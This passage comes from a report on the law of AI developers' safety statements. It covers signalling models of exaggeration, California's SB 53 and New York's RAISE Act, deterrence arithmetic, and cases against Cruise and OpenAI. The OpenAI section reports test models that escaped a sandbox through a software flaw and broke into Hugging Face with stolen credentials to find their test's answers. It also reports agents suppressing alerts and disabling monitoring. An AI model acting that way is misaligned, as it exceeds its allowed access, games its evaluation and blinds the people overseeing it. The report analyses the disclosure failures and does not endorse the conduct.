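where the *e* on the right is the base of natural logarithms. A regulator that reads 0.69 infers that the true figure is 0.50. The developer hasn't fooled anyone, but it can't safely stop exaggerating, because the regulator would take an honest 0.50 to mean 0.32.

The scale stops at 1, which limits how far developers with the safest models can overstate their safety. At *k* = 0.5, every developer with safety above 0.76 reports 1, so the regulator cannot tell them apart and assumes 0.88 for all of them. Kartik proved that some developers at the top still give identical reports however heavy the penalty.

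| Penalty *k* | Share of developers reporting perfect safety | Exaggeration just below that group | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 0.37 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

The regulator is much better informed under even the lightest of these penalties than under cheap talk, which left a variance of 0.031 at the same bias. But nearly every developer still exaggerates and risks a penalty.

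Readers who take the figures literally do worst. At *k* = 0.5, such a customer overestimates safety by 0.16 on average. Kartik also showed that credulous readers can restrain a developer to some extent, since the developer does not want them to be wildly wrong. Suppose there is no legal penalty, but a one-in-three chance that the regulator takes figures literally. The developer then behaves as if *k* were 0.5, except that the report that hurts it least is *s* + 0.1 instead of the truth, because that is the figure it would most like a credulous regulator to believe. Exaggeration approaches 0.3 instead of 0.2, so the chance of a credulous regulator restrains the developer less than a fine would.

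### What California prohibits

California's SB 53 sets out two prohibitions in subdivision (e) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its own frontier AI framework.

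According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The law does not cover dangerous models that needed less computation.

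California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* subjects large frontier developers to civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this section.

The words "false or misleading" cover both lies and half-truths. The system card in the earlier hypothetical could violate subdivision (e), even though its count of 99 refusals in 100 requests was accurate, because the developer left out the results in another language.

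The law exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believes in its safeguards but never tested them may have acted in good faith, but a court could find its confidence unreasonable. Another developer might publish tests that support a reassuring conclusion while its executives know of private results that contradict it. An outsider could find that conclusion reasonable, but the developer did not state it in good faith. The developer in the earlier example, whose faulty software recorded successful cyberattacks as failures, would probably qualify if it had checked the software with ordinary care.

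This exemption covers only statements. The penalty section separately punishes a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, with no good-faith defence. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a sincere and reasonable reading of the framework could therefore excuse what OpenAI wrote about its compliance, but would not by itself excuse a breach.

Subdivision (e) applies wherever a developer makes the statement, including in interviews and advertisements, but its subject is narrower: catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for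 teenagers would normally fall under consumer law instead.

Legislators weakened the provision late in the process. According to the committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, they responded to opponents' concerns by adding the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### How other laws draw the line

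The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's two prohibitions and its exemption almost word for word. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California's, the penalties were originally higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, which gives the state more to compare with their conduct than California's requirement to describe only their approach.

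The EU's AI Act focuses on what developers tell officials. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Because the provision covers incomplete information, an omission can lead to a fine even if every sentence is accurate. The provision does not cover blog posts or interviews.

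In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices claims made to consumers. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) summarises its test as whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Under its substantiation doctrine, a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer that advertises untested safeguards as effective can therefore break the law even if the safeguards turn out to work.

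Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, a false or misleading statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the company acted with intent or recklessness (scienter) and that the statement caused their loss. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Buyers do not have to prove intent when they sue a company over a material misstatement in the documents it files when it first sells shares to the public, which gives Anthropic reason to be careful in its listing documents.

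| Law | Statements it covers | State of mind | Main financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; compliance with the framework | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests | Intentional or negligent | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
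| FTC rules | Claims to consumers | No intent needed | Usually none until the company breaks an order |
| Rule 10b-5 | Statements that affect investors | Intent or recklessness | Investors' losses |

Courts also dismiss many claims as puffery, meaning praise too general to count as a statement of fact. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers at Cooley, note in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that courts often treat broad statements about safety and responsible governance this way. "We take safety seriously" would probably count as puffery, while "outside experts tested every model before release" would not. A court can also test a statement that uses a technical term with a recognised definition, as in the investors' suit over Cruise's driverless cars.

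In Kartik's model, the puffery rule sets *k*, which scales the penalty for lying, at zero for vague praise and above zero for precise claims. This is harmless if readers ignore vague praise, as courts assume reasonable investors do. But receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment trusted unchecked messages more than they should have, so some readers probably believe vague praise. The rule also gives developers a reason to replace checkable claims with vague praise.

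### When a penalty deters

A fine *F* that the state imposes with probability *p* deters a false statement only if the developer's gain *g* is smaller than the expected fine:

$$g<pF .$$

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so if a false statement has a one-in-five chance of leading to that fine, the expected fine is $200,000. A developer that earns $5 million a day from a model makes that much in about an hour. Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would deter only false statements that gain the developer less than $1 million.

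Regulators elsewhere have also set fines below what companies gained by misleading customers. Rhodes and Wilson describe the maker of Nurofen, which sold four effectively identical painkillers for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its ordinary product. By one estimate, the strategy brought in 45 million Australian dollars, and the fine was 6 million.

Repeating a false claim can increase the maximum fine. If a developer makes the same false claim in 50 places and a court counts 50 violations, the maximum is $50 million in California and $148 million in New York. At *p* = 0.2, those maximums give expected fines of $10 million and $29.6 million. Neither law specifies how to count repeated statements, however, so a court might find only one violation. California's general law on unfair business practices might also apply. The California Attorney General lists its penalty as up to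 $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each deceived customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would be enough to match SB 53's maximum for one violation.

For most developers, lost business and private suits would probably cost more than the fine. Let *n* be the number of violations, *R* the business a developer loses if the state exposes the falsehood, *D* the damages it would pay to private plaintiffs, and *q* the chance that it has to pay them. The condition becomes

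$$g<p\,(nF+R)+qD .$$

The following figures are invented.

| Consequence | Cost if it happens | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for one violation | $1 million | 0.2 | $0.2 million |
| Lost business | $50 million | 0.2 | $10 million |
| Private suits | $150 million | 0.1 | $15 million |
| Total | | | $25.2 million |

This developer would not lie for a gain of $20 million, but the fine accounts for less than 1% of the deterrent. Restoring the $10 million maximum would raise the deterrent by $1.8 million. Doubling the chance of exposure to 0.4 would raise it by $10.2 million, even if private suits were unaffected. A law that forces developers to keep and publish records may therefore deter more lies by making exposure more likely than by imposing fines.

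Private plaintiffs cannot collect SB 53's penalty, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, so investors and customers have to rely on older laws. Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs to compare required reports with what the company told investors, and to use contradictions as evidence that a statement was false and that executives knew it. They give the example of a new Connecticut law that requires large frontier developers to send their directors quarterly summaries of staff reports about catastrophic risk. According to figures they cite, investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from 7 in 2023.

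Companies in other industries have faced large penalties for hiding hazards. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) cites GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion settlement in 2012, which covered its failure to disclose heart risks of the diabetes drug Avandia, and the $1.2 billion that Toyota paid over its handling of unintended acceleration. Both cases involved products already in wide use. An AI developer whose false assurance has not yet led to an accident could more easily argue that nobody suffered a loss.

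The gain from lying depends on how many other developers lie, but the condition above also treats it as fixed. A simplified version of Rhodes and Wilson's model shows why the gain varies. In it, half of all AI models are safe. The developer of an unsafe one earns nothing if it admits the hazard. If it claims to be safe, it earns $10 million multiplied by the probability readers assign to the claim being true.

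| Expected penalty | Unsafe developers that claim to be safe | Readers' confidence in a claim of safety |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million or less | 100% | 50% |
| $6 million | 67% | 60% |
| $8 million | 25% | 80% |
| $10 million or more | 0% | 100% |

An expected penalty of $200,000 would have no effect here. Every unsafe developer would still claim to be safe, so readers would learn nothing from the claim. As the expected penalty rises from $5 million to $10 million, developers lie less often, but each remaining lie becomes more convincing.

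Rhodes and Wilson found that consumers often do best when penalties eliminate false advertising altogether if the low-quality product is especially harmful or unsafe. In other cases, consumers can benefit when a regulator tolerates some false claims, because doubts about quality force a monopolist to lower its prices. The argument for tolerance therefore applies better to overpriced painkillers than to dangerous AI models. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product and gained nothing from a lower price.

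*Regulating Product Communication* models competing firms that set prices and may lie about quality. In the model, low fines are always worse than none, and high fines help only if honest disclosure is fairly cheap. This result depends on how fines change prices and disclosure in a consumer market, so it is weak evidence against SB 53, which aims to prevent disasters. But it does suggest that a token penalty is not necessarily better than none.

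### Does liability make developers say less?

A developer can avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk by saying nothing about it, so critics can object that subdivision (e) punishes only companies that speak openly.

The risk of a legal dispute discourages some statements more than others. Suppose that any public statement about catastrophic risk has a 1% chance of starting a dispute that costs the developer $2 million, even if it wins. The expected cost is $20,000. A developer would still make a marketing claim worth $5 million, but it would have a financial reason to withhold a researcher's blog post about an uncertain danger, worth perhaps $10,000 in goodwill, even though the public may learn more from the post. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the chance of losing, but a developer might still have to pay lawyers to prove that it applies.

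Precise statements carry more legal risk than vague ones. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because a court is less likely to measure it against a specific definition. They also suggest checking statements to investors for words such as "all" and "every". This advice is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, and some of it would make statements more accurate. But a company that replaced "we tested all deployed models for this capability" with "we test our models carefully" would tell readers less.

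Penalties can also discourage developers from sharing useful but uncertain information. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, studied firms that know how likely their product is to be good but must pay to find out whether it is. An AI developer might similarly know that its training methods usually produce safe models, while a conclusive test of its latest model would be expensive. If the penalty for a false claim were unlimited, the developer would have to pay for the test or say nothing. A moderate penalty would allow it to make what Corts calls a "speculative claim", letting customers know that the model is probably safe. Corts showed that allowing such claims can be best for society, although some will be false.

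The argument is weaker where a mistake could kill people. A regulator can also penalise the lack of testing directly, as the FTC's substantiation doctrine does. Corts (2013), in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims*, found that requiring companies to test before making specific claims often informs buyers better than a ban on false claims alone. For AI, a testing requirement is also easier to enforce than a ban on false claims. Nobody may ever discover how hazardous a model was, but an investigator with access to the developer's files can find out whether the developer ran the test. SB 53's requirement that statements be reasonable could work similarly if courts decide that an untested assurance is unreasonable. A developer could still safely make a speculative claim by describing it as one, for example by writing that it expects the model to be safe but has not finished testing.

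Marinovic and Varas modelled a company whose value can rise or fall and whose managers see the changes before investors do. Announcing good news costs the company money, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets. Hiding bad news costs nothing at first, but the news may come out on its own, and the company then faces a lawsuit for concealing it. This risk pushes managers to admit some bad news early. Investors therefore treat silence as a good sign, so managers with moderately good news no longer need to pay to announce it. The company publishes less good news, but investors can end up just as well informed at lower cost.

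The result depends on punishing concealment. If a developer faced a lawsuit whenever a hidden incident came to light, a year without reported incidents would be mildly reassuring. Subdivision (e) punishes what developers say, so it cannot by itself make their silence reassuring. Even in Marinovic and Varas's model, silence cannot be completely reassuring, because if investors took it as proof of good news, every company with bad news would stay silent. In equilibrium, managers therefore disclose bad news only some of the time.

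A large developer can't satisfy SB 53's reporting duties by saying nothing, and subdivision (e) discourages it from making false statements in the required documents. The developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of its own internal use. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state quarterly summaries on internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

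Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release could endanger public safety or security or violate other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A marked redaction is better for readers than an unmarked omission because it removes much of the doubt that lets bad results stay hidden in Dye's model. Keeping the full copy also makes it riskier for developers to redact material improperly.

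The duties still allow developers to leave much undisclosed. A developer that never ran a test has no results to summarise, and frontier developers below the revenue threshold need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. No duty covers interviews, blog posts or staff research, so liability is most likely to discourage voluntary statements of that kind. For large developers, the combined law probably increases the amount of checkable information but makes their unscripted remarks more guarded.

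Kartik's theory is more optimistic. In an extension of the model, developers always want to look as safe as possible, and can stay silent or report a range at no cost. There is still an equilibrium in which readers are sceptical enough of silence and vague claims to drive unravelling, and no developer gains by being vague. A specialist regulator might be almost that sceptical, but the participants in Jin and colleagues' experiments were not, and most customers probably aren't either.

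### The law in December 2026

California's law has been in force since January. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is already testing how far a state can go in making AI companies publish information. It is challenging a separate California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

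xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets were valuable because they were secret, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

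A federal judge refused on 4 March to block the law while the case continued. xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge reasoned that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, California replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). US courts generally let states regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech.

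The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily block enforcement of the law against xAI, so even a win for the company would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

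Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November the same court let California require companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A summary of training data looks more like the emissions disclosures the court allowed, because it describes what the company itself did. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk involve more prediction, like the financial-risk reports. The comparison is only rough, since the two AI laws serve different purposes from the climate laws and require different information.

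A broad ruling in xAI's favour would help developers challenge SB 53's reporting duties. The ban on misleading statements would be easier to defend, at least for advertising and other commercial claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. If courts struck down the duties but upheld the ban, California could still punish a developer for a misleading safety report but could no longer require developers to publish one.

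## Cases against Cruise, OpenAI and other developers

Courts have had few chances to decide whether an AI developer's safety statements were misleading, and the most detailed record comes from a case about driverless cars. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), admitted in 2024 that it had given a federal regulator a false report about a crash. The most important case about frontier AI, California's suit against OpenAI, began only in November 2026, so the state's claims are still allegations.

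### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company then told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

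The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a mandatory report that left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the written account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

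Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, even though the regulator had the video within a day. The video contradicted Cruise's summary, but an official who read only the summary would have thought that the car hit the pedestrian and stayed where it was. A system card could mislead in the same way if its summary left out a bad result that appeared in its tables.

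Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. NHTSA separately fined the company $1.5 million for failing to report details of the crash, according to KSFO, a San Francisco radio station. Together, the fines were less than 0.01% of Cruise's early 2021 valuation of about $30 billion.

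California's response harmed Cruise more. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits after finding that its cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public, and Cruise then stopped operating nationwide. The crash would have caused some of this harm even if Cruise had been candid. But investors who later sued also cite an administrative ruling that Cruise had "misled the DMV" by withholding information.

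The investors allege that Cruise also told the press that the car had come to a complete stop on impact, and that it gave out incomplete video. They say Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, and other senior people knew about the dragging within hours. They also say that a law firm's internal investigation, which Cruise published, found that Vogt had knowingly directed the false statements.

In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan let these claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reports that she found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had misdirected investors "to cover up the truth". She did not rule on whether they had done so, because at this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

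### Why "Level 4" mattered and "fully driverless" did not

The investors also objected to what Cruise and GM had said about the technology in the years before the crash. They cited former employees, media reports and complaints to the DMV as evidence that the cars often stalled, drove erratically and needed frequent help from remote staff. Kumar treats similar-sounding phrases very differently in the opinion, which appears on FindLaw as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

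| Phrase | How a reasonable investor could read it | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | No safety driver in the car | Claim dismissed |
| "The human out of the loop" | No human input at all | Claim continued |
| "Level 4" | As the industry's published scale defines it | Claim continued against Cruise and two of its executives |

"Fully driverless" could mean either that nobody sits at the wheel or that no human helps at all. Kumar chose the first meaning because GM's executives had explained the phrase as having no driver in the car, and Cruise's safety report had described its remote operators. A 2023 Cruise blog post came closer to a false claim by saying that a fully driverless car must drive autonomously "100% of the time". But the next sentence contrasted such cars with ones that need an alert safety driver, so Kumar held that the post did not rule out remote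 help either.

Daniel Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, had gone further in October 2021, telling investors that the human was out of the loop. Remote staff are part of the loop even though they are not in the car, and the defendants did not deny that humans helped operate the vehicles.

"Level 4" comes from a scale of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society. Cruise argued that the term was interchangeable with "fully driverless". Kumar disagreed, and Pao and colleagues explain that the published definition gave the court a standard for judging Cruise's statements. In Sobel's terms, a claim of "Level 4" could be a lie because the term had an accepted meaning, whereas the meaning of "fully driverless" depended on its context.

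Kumar's reading of "fully driverless" assumes a careful audience. An investor with $1 million at stake might read the safety report and learn about the remote operators, but a passenger who saw the phrase in an advertisement probably would not. The ruling therefore shows that the phrase did not mislead a reasonable investor, but leaves open whether it misled the public.

Regulators' records helped the investors plead their claims about the crash. Investors who allege fraud must identify each false statement in their complaint, along with signs of intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand any of the company's internal documents. Cruise was legally required to report the crash, which created a record of what happened, and the full account became public after the DMV suspended the permits. Pao and colleagues say that the court compared this record with Cruise's public statements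 and found the gaps large enough to support both falsity and intent.

GM and Cruise argued in November 2024 that Cruise's agreement with the Justice Department did not help the investors' case, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. The argument has some merit, since an admission about a report to NHTSA does not prove that Cruise deceived people who bought GM's shares. To show that the misstatements caused their losses, the investors point to falls in GM's share price of about 2.3%, 4.8% and just over 3% as the facts emerged.

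Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Kumar dismissed GM and its executives from the case in February 2026 because they had not made the remaining misstatements about Cruise's readiness for business. At the end of May, the investors asked to proceed as a class. Cruise has admitted to misleading its regulator, but the court has not decided whether it defrauded investors, only that the claim can proceed.

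### OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that the results would be accurate. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service for downloading software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with open internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and they broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

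Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI later said that the incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customer data was accessed.

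California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A year earlier, Bonta had negotiated with OpenAI over its change of corporate structure and announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He now alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development first.

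Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, he also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own *Preparedness Framework* called for. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents, according to the complaint.

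Bonta is less definite about what OpenAI knew. He alleges that it knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew its assurances were wrong, but if it missed them, it may have believed what it said. Ignorance is usually a good defence against a charge of lying, but a poor one for a developer that claimed to be monitoring closely, because a developer that learns of a breakout from the victim was not watching well enough.

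Only OpenAI could see its sandboxes and logs, so outsiders could not test these assurances until the models attacked someone who could detect the attack.

OpenAI has some possible defences. A court might treat "robust" as puffery because the word is so vague, although a claim that a sandbox had no route to the internet would be easier to test. OpenAI had also acknowledged in February, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, that it monitored internal use only after the fact, so a careful reader would not have assumed constant supervision. But the same passage could hurt OpenAI by showing that it knew about the gap months before the attack.

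### Eighty incidents and a disputed subpoena

Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The account of the admission comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit, so the admission is best treated as alleged until OpenAI confirms it or the court sees the original.

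If both figures count the same thing, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. How badly this misled people depends on what the missing incidents were. Fifty brief escapes that harmed nobody would add little to what the public had learned from the attack on Hugging Face, but even a few more attacks on outsiders would add a lot. It also matters how OpenAI presented the 27 incidents, since listing them as examples would be a smaller fault than implying that there were no others.

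California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI has since refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta described what the company did hand over as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

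Bonta did not give OpenAI's silence the benefit of the doubt that developers enjoy in Dye's model, because he knew from the figure of more than 80 that the company had something to describe. He drew the sceptical conclusion that unravelling predicts, and wrote that the known attacks might be only "the tip of the iceberg".

OpenAI may have had reasons other than concealment for a slow or partial answer to the September subpoena. Fewer than seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the suit, and accounts of how agents escaped could help attackers. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, so anything it handed over might have added to its legal risk. A company must still answer a valid subpoena, but these possible reasons make a slow or partial answer weaker evidence of what the records contain.

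OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, stronger safeguards and the new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company's formal answer in court may argue differently.

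The point about other laboratories does not rebut the main allegation, because if every developer struggles to contain its models, an assurance that one of them has done so is more likely to be false. Most of the reports Pusateri cited also came after the attack, so they cannot make the earlier assurances accurate. They are better evidence that OpenAI has become more open. Boone notes that Bonta himself draws on OpenAI's publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

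### The claims, and the absence of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions cover interference with rights that a community shares. Only the ban on fraudulent practices is mainly about deception. Bonta could win on nuisance by proving that OpenAI's tests endangered the public, even if everything the company had published was true. A victory for the state would therefore not necessarily mean that a court had found OpenAI's disclosures misleading.

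Bonta wants a court order to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The order and the claim on profits could matter far more to OpenAI.

The caption does not mention SB 53, whose duty to report incidents did not apply. According to KQED, the duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state took the same view.

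The ban on misleading statements fit the case better, since OpenAI's assurances concerned its control over models that can carry out cyberattacks. But Bonta would have had to connect those assurances to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and then overcome the good-faith exemption. That exemption would be a real obstacle to the "missed" version of his allegation.

SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks raises a different problem. Bonta's allegation about monitoring rests on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but in May, two months before the attack, OpenAI had named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that counts under California law. Having two frameworks helps OpenAI because proving a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* might not prove a breach of SB 53.

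The older laws also offer more remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests. SB 53 is absent from the caption because Bonta did not make it a separate claim, but it could still play a part in the case, since a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices to enforce other statutes.

OpenAI has asked California to close part of the gap. In August it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the proposal might protect the public but also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. The request suggests that OpenAI saw the existing law as largely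 not covering such tests, though it doesn't settle what the company believed about its own monitoring in July.

### Claims about chatbots and medical software

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn users that it could be dangerous. The suit relies partly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In October, OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

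Florida's case against OpenAI combines an assurance with an omission. Calling a product "safe and reliable" is close to puffery, but adding "for children" makes the claim more specific and raises the question of how the product behaves with them. The state must still prove what OpenAI told the public and what the company knew. Showing that some users suffered terrible outcomes would not be enough, because a product can harm people even if its maker described the risks accurately.

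Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and could have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed that if it uses such figures in marketing, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

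A precise error rate can be hard to check. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised rate, a hospital that carefully reviewed 1,000 summaries would still have had a 90% chance of finding no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have needed to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. For most customers, the figure was therefore nearly as hard to verify as a general promise of accuracy. Publishing the method helps because an expert can judge it without repeating the whole test.

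### What a handful of cases cannot show

The cases differ in how the statements could mislead, and in how much anyone has established.

| Statement | Audience | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's crash report | Federal regulator | Omission that made the report false | Admitted |
| Cruise's account of the crash to the press | Public and investors | False statement and omission | Alleged; judge found it plausible |
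| "Level 4" | Investors | False statement, judged by a technical definition | Alleged; case continues |
| OpenAI's monitored, contained testing | Users and public | Uncheckable assurance | Alleged |
| OpenAI's 27 disclosed incidents | Public | Omission | Alleged |
| ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Consumers | Broad assurance and missing warning | Alleged |
| Pieces' error rate | Hospitals | Figure that customers could hardly check | Settled without admission |

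These cases cannot be used to estimate how common misleading disclosure is, because a misleading statement leads to a lawsuit only if somebody discovers it and has a reason to sue. Suppose that developers make 1,000 safety statements, eight of which lead to lawsuits, and that every lawsuit is justified. The number of misleading statements would be 10 (1% of the total) if 80% of them end up in court, but 400 (40%) if only 2% do.

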